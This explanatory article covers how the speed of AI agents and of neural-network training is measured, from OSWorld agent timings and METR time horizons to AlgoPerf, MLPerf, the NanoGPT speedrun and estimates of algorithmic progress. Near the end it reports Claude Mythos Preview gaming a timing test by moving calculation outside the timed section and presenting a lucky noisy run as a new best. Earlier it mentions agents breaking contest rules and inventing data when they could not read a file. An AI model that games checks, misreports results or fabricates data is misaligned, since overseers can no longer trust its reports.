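*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) broke down the running time of two earlier agents on 39 OSWorld tasks. Agent S2 used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to plan each step and then reflect on its result. GTA1 used OpenAI's o3 to propose several plans and then judge which was best. Planning and reflection took 87% of Agent S2's time, while planning and judging took 97% of GTA1's. Carrying out the actions took less than 2% of either agent's time.

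Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because each prompt contained the history of all the steps before it. If the first step takes a seconds and each earlier step adds b seconds to the next, then n steps take

n·a + b·n(n − 1)/2

With a = 10 and b = 0.4, the fiftieth step takes about 30 seconds and all 50 steps together take 990 seconds. The first 25 take only 370 seconds, so halving the number of steps saves 63% of the time. A service can reduce the slowdown in later steps by storing the part of the prompt it has already processed.

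Repeated mistakes added many more steps. GTA1 used a smaller model to turn an instruction such as "click the Open button" into a position on the screen, and that model sometimes kept choosing the wrong position. When GTA1 tried to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome, it wasted 72 of its 100 steps in loops, one of which lasted 27 minutes. Across failed tasks longer than 50 steps, Abhyankar and colleagues classed 66% of the steps as wasted in this way.

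### Agents compared with people

To find out how many steps the tasks really need, Abhyankar and colleagues had two graduate students write a minimal sequence of actions for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. They report that the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, but these are not direct counts. They come from dividing the leading agent's success rate, 41.4%, by its efficiency score, which was 15.6% when each action counted as a step and 9.6% when actions that a person could do from one screenshot counted as a single step. The score is

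(average over all tasks of human steps / agent steps, counting failures as zero) × (1 − average steps on failed tasks / step limit)

The second factor lowers the score when failed attempts run long. An agent that took twice the human number of steps on every success, and averaged a quarter of its step limit on failures, would score 15.5%. The "2.7 times" figure could therefore describe an agent that took only twice as many steps as a human on the tasks it completed.

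In *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of office software tasks, agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks, where people averaged 5.6 steps, and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex tasks, where people averaged 41.4. Steps are only a rough guide to time, because a person may click in a second where one of these agents first spends half a minute planning.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured time directly in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*. They hired 48 people, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agents. On the tasks that both groups completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The agents also took 96.4% fewer actions, but that figure exaggerates the difference because an agent could write an entire file in one action, while a person's typing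 counted as many actions.

The agents in this study wrote programs for almost everything, including design work. A program can clean a whole spreadsheet in one step, whereas an agent that works through the screen has to find and click each control. This probably explains much of the contrast with OSWorld-Human, where an agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs.

Measuring speed only on completed tasks leaves out failures. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some agents invented data when they could not read a file. Checking for such errors also takes time. Wang and colleagues found that people who handed whole tasks to AI tools took 17.7% longer than people who worked without AI, partly because they had to check and debug the results. They may also have been less skilled at the tasks. People who used AI for particular steps were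 24.3% faster.

Newer agents have improved at screen-based work. Astra averaged 89.5 seconds on a selection of 50 tasks, while the published human reference for OSWorld is 112 seconds and covers all 369 original tasks. Because the task sets differ, these figures do not show that Astra is faster than people on the same work.

### Quicker steps, more copies or fewer steps

Someone who calls an agent "twice as fast" may mean that each step takes half as long, that twice as many copies are running, or that the agent needs half as many steps. Suppose an agent originally needs 100 steps of 10 seconds each, and every step depends on the previous one:

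| Change | Time per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 s | 3.6 |
| Each step takes 5 seconds | 500 s | 7.2 |
| Two copies run at once | 1,000 s | 7.2 |
| The agent needs 50 steps | 500 s | 7.2 |

All three changes double throughput, but a second copy does not shorten the wait for a user with one task. The second copy cannot start on step 51 while the first is on step 1, because step 51 depends on results that do not exist yet. Even with unlimited copies, a task takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps.

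In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR does not regard a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a single thousand-hour task, because they are easy to divide among a thousand copies of an agent. Its example of work that is harder to divide is debugging a complex system, where each fix can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

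Parallel work within a step can improve an agent's decisions without making the agent faster. GTA1 requested four plans in parallel at each step, but had to judge them before it could act. Abhyankar and colleagues asked GTA1 and Agent S2 to create a user account with access to only one folder. GTA1 needed 54 steps and Agent S2 needed 50, yet GTA1 took almost twice as long. The two agents used different models, so parallel planning may not account for the whole difference.

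Running several copies of an agent in parallel and keeping the first correct result can shorten a single task. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' tasks, tidying a column of film titles, five runs of Astra all succeeded but took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 steps. In the seven-step run, Astra entered formulas for successive rows and took 97 seconds, while in the two-step run it filled the whole column at once and took 40. Starting all five together would have produced a correct result in about 40 seconds. This method uses more computation, requires a quick way to recognise a correct result, and can be no faster than the quickest run.

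### Why METR's time horizon is not a speed

METR's time horizon is easy to mistake for a measure of speed because its unit is hours. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures, which can be written as

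probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the agent's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The formula doesn't include the agent's own running time, so two agents that succeed on the same tasks have the same horizon, even if one finishes a two-hour task in ten minutes and the other takes five hours. Running slowly can lower an agent's horizon only if the agent reaches the time limit on a run.

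A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours or saves anyone two hours. METR reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mostly because they take fewer actions. It does not publish exact times because these vary greatly with the provider and the software around the model.

The horizon also does not guarantee success on shorter tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

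The horizon also depends on which people and tasks METR uses. According to a note on the horizon's limitations (METR, 2026), top engineers would finish the tasks sooner than METR's contractors did, which would lower every horizon without any change in the agents. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. The uncertainty is large even within one set of tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

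To convert a horizon into time saved, researchers would have to measure separately how long a person spends writing instructions, waiting for the agent, checking its work and doing the remaining parts by hand. The METR author suggests getting these measurements from screen recordings or the logs of programming tools. Doubling the horizon might save less time than expected, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to fix.

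## Training time as the objective

Developers want to shorten neural network training because a large run can occupy thousands of GPUs. Training has no natural end, unlike sorting, which is finished when the list is in order. A network usually keeps improving, more and more slowly, for as long as someone trains it, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as finished before timing a run.

### Time to a target

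Researchers usually measure training speed by time-to-target, the wall-clock time until the model first reaches a chosen quality level. They fix the task, the quality level and the hardware beforehand. They normally measure quality by the error on a validation set of examples left out of the training data, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

Comparing whole training curves rarely shows clearly which run was faster. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) plots the validation error of two ResNet-50 runs that ended at 24.0% and 24.4%. The curves crossed several times, so which run was faster depends on the target error. The run that was behind for much of the training overtook the other near the end.

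An easy target can also favour the wrong method. As a run goes on, most training recipes lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2026) found that lowering it can change which of two methods is ahead late in training, so a comparison partway through can mislead. Dahl and colleagues recommend a target close to the best result that standard methods reach reliably.

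### AlgoPerf's rules

Dahl and colleagues introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the MLCommons consortium that times training algorithms. A training algorithm here is mainly the optimiser, the rule that updates the parameters after each batch of examples, and its settings. AlgoPerf has eight main workloads, including image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Entrants may choose how to update the parameters, how to select examples and how many to put in each batch, but they may not change the model.

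Many researchers count training steps instead of seconds because step counts don't depend on the machine, but a step can take longer with one optimiser than with another. If one optimiser needs 10,000 steps of 0.2 seconds and another needs 8,000 steps of 0.3 seconds, the second takes 20% fewer steps but 20% more time. AlgoPerf's entrants may also redefine what a step does, so they could lower the count by putting more work into each step. Counting gradients (the calculations that show which way to move each parameter) has the same weakness, since algorithms differ in which gradients they compute and on how many examples.

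Step counts also miss some advantages. One algorithm may do useful work while the GPU would otherwise wait for data, and another may use less memory and so allow larger batches. Dahl and colleagues chose wall-clock time for these reasons, although it also depends on programming quality and delays in reading data. They expect these effects to be small when the training program runs alone on a single machine.

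That machine has eight Nvidia V100 GPUs with 16 GB of memory each. Entrants may tune on other hardware, but official timings must come from this system. The rules ban faster GPU kernels and changes to PyTorch because any entrant could benefit from them. They also ban a trick that resembles hiding work in another GPU stream. The clock stops while the benchmark evaluates the model, and entries may not schedule computation for these pauses.

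To set each target, Dahl and colleagues tried four standard optimisers with 200 combinations of settings each, using three-quarters of the time that entrants would get. They retrained the best combination 20 times from different random starting points and took the median validation error as the target. Using the median prevented a single lucky run from setting the target, but it also meant that the best combination reached the target in only about half of the 20 runs.

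Small changes to a workload can change which optimiser is better. On one image-recognition network, the Nesterov optimiser had a test error of 3.8%, compared with 4.1% for AdamW. When Dahl and colleagues changed the stride (the spacing at which the network's filters sample the image) in the last block of layers, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's rose only to 4.2%. Starting Nesterov with a low learning rate brought its error back to 3.8%. AlgoPerf therefore also tests entries on modified workloads, drawn at random after the deadline. An entry that fails a modified workload gets no credit for the original.

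### Who pays for tuning

Most optimisers have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Dahl and colleagues measured how much these matter by trying 100 combinations for each of four optimisers on eight workloads. Every combination did at least 16.9% worse on one or more workloads than the best combination for that workload. An optimiser that trains quickly after a month of tuning may be less useful than one that works without tuning, so a benchmark needs rules about how much tuning to allow and whether to count it in the training time.

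AlgoPerf runs two contests. In the external-tuning contest, the entrant specifies a range for each setting, the organisers try several combinations, and only the fastest successful run counts. This imitates a team that can try all the combinations at once on several machines. The original rules allowed 20 combinations, but the first competition allowed five. The organisers repeat the procedure five times and take the median. In the self-tuning contest, the algorithm has to choose its own settings during the timed run, and the time limit is three times as long.

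The two contests measure time differently. If each of five trials takes ten hours, the external-tuning time is ten hours, although the machines ran for a total of 50 hours. The total would matter more to a developer with one machine.

Each entry's score combines its results on the eight workloads. Let r be the entry's time on a workload divided by the fastest entry's time. The score is defined as an area under a curve, but it works out as the average over all eight workloads of

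(4 − r)/3

with zero for any workload where the entry fails or r exceeds 4. An entry that takes twice as long as the fastest gets 0.67 for that workload. One failure can lower the score by at most an eighth, which is much gentler than SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean, where a single bad task could dominate.

### What the first competition found

The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that scoring them took about 49,240 hours on the eight-GPU machines, or more than five and a half years on a single machine.

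An entry based on Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning contest. Widely used optimisers such as Adam scale each parameter's update separately, while Shampoo also uses relationships between parameters. That requires more calculation per step, so a step count would have hidden part of its cost. These are the running times as shares of the time limit:

| Workload | Baseline | Distributed Shampoo | Fastest valid entry |
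|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Images, ResNet-50 | failed | failed | 0.97 |
| Images, vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Predicting molecular properties | 0.42* | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

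(*This time did not count towards the baseline's score, because the baseline failed the modified workload.)

Shampoo was fastest on only two workloads, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. It won because it was close to the fastest on most of the others. Its score, calculated from these times, is about 0.78.

Kasimbeg and colleagues report that it was about 28% faster than the baseline on average. The geometric mean of the eight time ratios matches this figure if ResNet-50 counts as a tie, so "28% faster" means 28% less time, or a speedup of 1.39x. This average treats a failed run as reaching the target just after the time limit. The entry CASPR Adaptive came third by average speedup, although it had a valid time on only four of the eight workloads. The official score penalises failures more heavily.

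Only one entry, which used the Schedule Free AdamW optimiser, beat the baseline in the self-tuning contest, taking about 8% less time on average. Although it did no tuning outside the timed run, it was also about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads both completed. Shampoo, with its five trials, was about 24% faster still.

The ResNet-50 results show how sensitive time-to-target can be when the target is strict. Only one entry reached the target reliably. The baseline, Shampoo and another entry each reached it in at least one of their five repetitions and narrowly missed it in the rest. A slightly easier target could have turned several of these failures into valid times.

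### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training, MLCommons' other training benchmark, also measures time-to-target, but it mainly compares hardware and systems. In its Closed Division, companies may use any machine, but their program must be mathematically equivalent to a reference version. In its Open Division, they may also change the model and the algorithm. Dahl and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from an Open result whether a better algorithm or more computation saved the time.

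Version 6.0, from June 2026, has seven benchmarks. According to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, two of them are new and train mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Nvidia was the only company whose hardware appeared in all seven, and it reported the shortest time in each. NVIDIA lists these results among others:

| Model | GPUs | Minutes to target | GPU-hours |
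|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1,024 | 4.46 | 76 |

The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the time. The smallest model took more than twice as long as DeepSeek-V3, but it used an eighth as many GPUs and had its own target. Companies choose how many GPUs to use, so a record can come from either a larger machine or a better one. Timing also stops when a model reaches the benchmark's target, so none of these figures is the time needed to train a finished model.

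### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Competitors must train a neural network "to ≤3.28 validation loss on FineWeb using 8x NVIDIA H100s", according to a copy of the contest's instructions at Ecosyste.ms. FineWeb is a collection of web text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The target comes from programmer Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Unlike AlgoPerf's entrants, competitors may change the model and write faster kernels, and they need to succeed on only one workload.

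The first record, from May 2024, was 45 minutes. The same run took 90 minutes on eight A100s, according to an older copy of the instructions at Ecosyste.ms, so changing the GPUs alone halved the time. By January 2025 the record was down to about 3 minutes. It stayed there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

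The record reached 81.2 seconds in May 2026 (djdumpling, *modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). A post from the following month, collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), reports 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast as the first record. That figure comes from social media rather than the contest's own record list, and someone may have beaten it since.

The contest rewards any change that saves time, whether the change reduces the number of operations or makes the GPUs perform them faster. The known changes can be divided roughly like this:

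| Change | How it saves time |
|---|---|
| Muon, a new optimiser | Fewer training steps |
| A learned gate on the attention layers (the 81.2-second record) | 30 fewer steps |
| Limiting attention to nearby words | Fewer operations per step |
| FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for restricted attention | Fewer operations, performed efficiently |
| 8-bit numbers in the output layer | Faster arithmetic on the H100 |
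| FlashAttention 3, a library of attention kernels | Better use of the H100 |
| Merging the steps of the loss calculation into one kernel | Less memory traffic |

The total time does not show how much each group contributed, and some of the savings depend on the GPU. For example, an A100 has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so that change would not speed up its arithmetic. Training in fewer steps should carry over to other hardware more easily.

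METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes, a speedup of 31x. Changes rated shallow or moderate, such as upgrading a library or adapting a known method, produced a speedup of about 21x. Because speedups multiply, the deeper ideas contributed 31/21, or about 1.5x. Imported ideas contributed 6.7x, adapted ideas 3.0x and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6x. Adopting FlexAttention alone gave a 30% speedup, mostly by switching to a library others had written.

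The average record cut the time by only about 4%, and some recent gains have been smaller. The attention gate saved 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%, after what djdumpling calls "dozens of failed experiments". The recorded time excludes those experiments, just as AlgoPerf's external-tuning contest excludes the slower trials. METR points out that the record list contains only ideas that worked, so it doesn't show how much effort each gain took.

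A method that wins at this size may help less with larger models. Developers have used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so it is useful beyond the contest. But Wen et al. found that the speedup from Muon and similar optimisers over AdamW shrank from 1.4x for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1x for models with 1.2 billion. The speedrun's model is near the small end of that range.

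### Asking AI agents to repeat the records

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether AI agents could reproduce the speedrun's improvements. They made 19 tasks from the first 21 records, leaving out one that came only from upgrading PyTorch. In each task, the agent received one record's training program and had to match the speed of the next record. It could write a new version, run it on eight H100s, look at the result and try again, for up to 20 hours.

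Some agents also received hints about what the human programmer had changed. There were three kinds: pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a description in ordinary language, and a short text written like a research paper.

The score is the share of the human time saving that the agent recovered:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the humans cut the program's running time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cut it to 9, the agent scores 50%. An agent that makes the program slower scores below zero.

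Zhao and colleagues tested four language models with five search methods, which differed in how the agent chose which version to work on next. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human gain on average. OpenAI's o3-mini generally did best with hints:

| Hints given to o3-mini | Share of the human gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| Description | 16–26% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
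| Pseudocode and description | 27–38% |
| All three | 24–46% |

The ranges cover the five search methods. Adding a description to the pseudocode made o3-mini's results worse, although the description was correct. Zhao and colleagues suspect the model had trouble using longer prompts. In a separate test on the FlexAttention record, they gave o3-mini documentation for the tool, and its score fell from 10% to 6%.

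Small errors also built up. When o3-mini started each task from its own previous program rather than the human-written one, it recovered about 60% of the first gain, about 20% of the second and none of the third.

The average gives every record equal weight, whether it saved minutes or seconds, which is a problem when gains are small. On a record that saved 0.6 seconds, like the one from May 2026, a timing error of 0.3 seconds would change an agent's score by 50 percentage points. Newer models may also have seen the winning programs in their training data, so a higher score could partly reflect memorization.

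### AI agents that set records

The models that Zhao and colleagues tested are now old, and newer agents have helped set records. METR counts four official records up to April 2026 that credit both an AI system and a person. Hiverge improved the skip connections and the communication between GPUs, Locus merged the loss calculation into one kernel, and Aster improved memory access in a kernel. Station changed the learning-rate schedule, trained on shorter texts first, and found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, an error that people had missed for months.

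METR rates none of these four changes as deep, but recent human records looked similar, and four cases are too few to show a difference between AI and human records. The teams did not disclose how much computation the agents used, how many attempts failed or how much a person guided them. A group called Recursive also used AI assistance to set the 77.34-second record. That record cut the previous time of 79.7 seconds by 3%, several times the 0.7% gain from the attention gate.

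Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude on a version of the NanoGPT contest where the goal was to reach the target in fewer training steps. The mark to beat was 3,500 steps. The company reported that people intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or spent too long on one method. In one important case, they had to explain that the agents should keep reducing the number of steps after beating the mark, although the written instructions already said so. Because the contest counted steps, its results don't show whether training took less time.

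### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test the company runs each time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to cut its running time as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests of correctness. Claude can rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

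Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model that April, gives the later results. The last column below shows how long a program that originally took 100 seconds would take after each speedup:

| Who optimised the code | Average speedup | New time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3x | 33 s |
| Skilled person, four to eight hours | 4x | 25 s |
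| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53x | 6.0 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x | 2.9 s |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 51.91x | 1.9 s |

Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". A 52x speedup means 98% of the original running time was avoidable, which is unlikely in code that experts have already tuned. In the NanoGPT speedrun, 36 contributors took almost two years to reach 31x, and some recent records saved less than 1%.

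Anthropic considers the comparison between models, and with a skilled person, more informative than the multiple itself. This is reasonable because the models and the person all start from the same code. The rise from 3x to 52x in under a year is strong evidence that Claude became much better at this kind of task. The 52x result does not mean that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as the person who reached 4x, because the person's result covers only four to eight hours and the figures don't show how far someone could get in a week.

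The size of a speedup is a poor guide to the effort it represents. Another task in the same system card asks the model to make a kernel faster, and Anthropic equates a 4x speedup with one hour of human work, 200x with eight hours and 300x with 40. On the training code, 4x represents four to eight hours. Results also depend on the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190x on the kernel with the standard software and 427x with an experimental version.

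Anthropic intended these tasks to show that a model lacked certain research abilities. Recent models pass the thresholds on almost all of them, so Anthropic no longer uses the results for that purpose. It also found an error that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context instead of the million they could have used, and it reran the tests for Opus 4.6.

The test has been gamed as well. In one attempt, Mythos Preview found a function that the program called outside the timed section and moved the relevant calculation there, so the timed section only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excludes attempts that its checks flag, and people reviewed all the top-scoring ones.

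In a separate optimisation job at Anthropic, Mythos Preview exploited timing noise. After it had finished improving a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a faster time by chance. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a 7.473-microsecond run as a new best. The apparent 1.4% gain came entirely from choosing the fastest run.

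### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

AI systems have also sped up kernels outside such tests. One example METR mentions is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, but METR classes such reports as anecdotes. Applying Amdahl's law in reverse is one way to check them.

Making a kernel 1.25x as fast reduces the time spent in it by a fifth. If a developer reports that this speedup cut training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the original run. A claimed 10% cut would mean that the kernel had taken half of the run, which an engineer could check by timing each part of the program.

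## Separating algorithmic efficiency from hardware throughput

A better optimiser and a faster kernel can both shorten a training run, but the total time does not show whether the run needed fewer operations or the chips performed them faster. To separate these effects, a researcher needs a simple formula for training time and a more complicated estimate of how many operations a given result requires.

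### Four ways to halve training time

A training run takes

training time = C / (N × P × U)

where C is the number of FLOP the run needs, N is the number of chips, P is the peak FLOP/s of each chip and U is the utilisation. Suppose a run needs 10²⁴ FLOP and has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a utilisation of 0.4. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the run takes 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

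| Change | Wall-clock time | Chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 days | 694,000 | 10²⁴ |
| Halve C | 1.4 days | 347,000 | 5 × 10²³ |
| Double U | 1.4 days | 347,000 | 10²⁴ |
| Double P | 1.4 days | 347,000 | 10²⁴ |
| Double N | 1.4 days | 694,000 | 10²⁴ |

All four changes halve the time, but only halving C lowers both chip-hours and FLOP. Doubling N leaves chip-hours unchanged, because twice as many chips run for half as long.

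A faster kernel usually raises U and leaves C unchanged, so it may not count as algorithmic efficiency if the researcher measures that in FLOP. Most programmers would call FlashAttention an algorithm, for example, but it computes the same attention step as older kernels and is faster because it moves less data between memory and chip. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, list it among the advances that save time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

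Utilisation, U, cannot exceed 1, so better kernels and communication could make the example run at most 2.5 times as fast, but it is not known how far C can fall.

The four factors affect one another. Adding chips tends to lower U, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging data. A chip with twice the peak rate but the same memory bandwidth may bring little benefit, as the roofline model predicts. P also depends partly on software, since switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can raise the peak rate of the same chip. N × P × U can therefore rise without new hardware.

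### Estimating the computation a better method saves

Any measure of algorithmic efficiency has to specify a result, because the computation needed depends on the result the developer wants. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines training efficiency by the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, and distinguishes it from the amount of computation a dollar buys. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level and a new one needs C′, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is C/C′.

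*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) provides an early estimate for image recognition. By 2019, the training FLOP needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, as the formula implies.

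For language models, the best-known historical estimate is statistical. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

loss = E + A/M^α + B/D^β

Here M is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The paper then assumed that progress acts like extra parameters and data, so that a model from a later year behaves as if M and D were larger than they are, by factors that grow exponentially with time. Fitting this to hundreds of published models gave a total gain of about 22,000x from 2012 to 2023, with the computation needed for a given loss halving about every eight months.

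Such a fit does not reliably separate the effects of better methods from those of more computation, because both increased over the same years. It also falsely assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by one of the paper's authors, reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

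### Removing one innovation at a time

Experiments can separate causes that history mixed together. In an ablation, the researcher removes one innovation from a modern training recipe and measures how much more computation the model then needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this with small Transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They tested five kinds of component:

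- activation functions, which are the nonlinear steps inside each layer
- positional encodings, which tell the model the order of the tokens
- normalisation
- learning-rate schedules
- optimisers

Most of the changes gave less than a 2x gain. Normalisation and the choice of optimiser mattered most, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed.

The gains from individual innovations also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading type of language model before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the Transformer would need 21.7 times less computation, but they measured a reduction of only 7.9 times. For example, two innovations that each make training more stable may partly solve the same problem, so combining them helps less than their separate results suggest.

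Some innovations were too hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: about 2x for mixture-of-experts models, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better tokenizers. The total comes to roughly 76x. This may be too high because it multiplies separate gains, a method that had already overstated their combined effect. The historical estimate of 22,000x is about 290 times larger.

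### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the missing gains appear only in larger models. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and plotted the lowest loss each type had reached against the computation used. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, from every value. The remaining loss followed a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the line was steeper for Transformers than for LSTMs.

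At a remaining loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer, and at the harder target of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the lines to the scale of models from 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. However, when Gundlach and colleagues undid the main improvements to the Transformer since 2017, the slope barely changed, so those improvements reduce computation by about the same proportion at every scale tested.

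They identified a second gain that grows with scale, which comes from dividing added computation better between a larger model and more training data. In an influential 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results at the small scales Kaplan's team tested, but following the older rule wastes more computation as training runs get larger.

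At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, the estimated gains over an LSTM are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing model and data size | 3.7x | 16% |
| The other innovations | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360x | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total, with shares calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, 3,360x is about 2.1x a year, while the historical estimate of 22,000x is about 2.5x a year. The totals differ by a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, untested innovations or errors in the slopes.

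The slopes are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 extends the line by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to train large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the one tested. The estimate of the rebalancing gain assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule and then switched, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total, so the ranking of causes is more trustworthy than the figure of 3,360x.

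### Why there is no single multiplier

The algebra shows why a steeper line matters so much. Let the remaining loss be a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the new method's computation gives

gain at C = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the computation the old method uses. If the slopes α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain keeps growing.

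With invented slopes of α = 0.06 and β = 0.09, the exponent is 1/3, so the gain grows tenfold with every thousandfold increase in computation. A method that saves a factor of 10 at 10¹⁶ FLOP saves a factor of 100 at 10¹⁹ and 1,000 at 10²². A claim of "a 100x improvement" is therefore incomplete without the scale, just as the speedup from a better sorting program depends on the length of the list.

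Yearly rates of progress also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a laboratory adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer, invents nothing afterwards, and enlarges its runs each year at the historical pace of about 4.1x. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at 2x relative to an ordinary Transformer. Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows that the laboratory has stopped improving its methods.

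If most of the gains depend on scale, developers with large budgets have benefited far more than those with small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have produced only about a 20x gain, less than the 32x they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. Scale dependence also makes good ideas hard to recognise, because a method that improves faster with scale can look mediocre, or even worse than the old one, in a small-scale experiment.

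### Current yearly estimates

Recent estimates for language models range from about 3x a year to about 60x, and the gap widens as the gains compound. At 3x a year, the run in the example would need a ninth of its FLOP after two years. On the same chips at the same utilisation, it would then take 7.7 hours, compared with 16 minutes at 16x a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that

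capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

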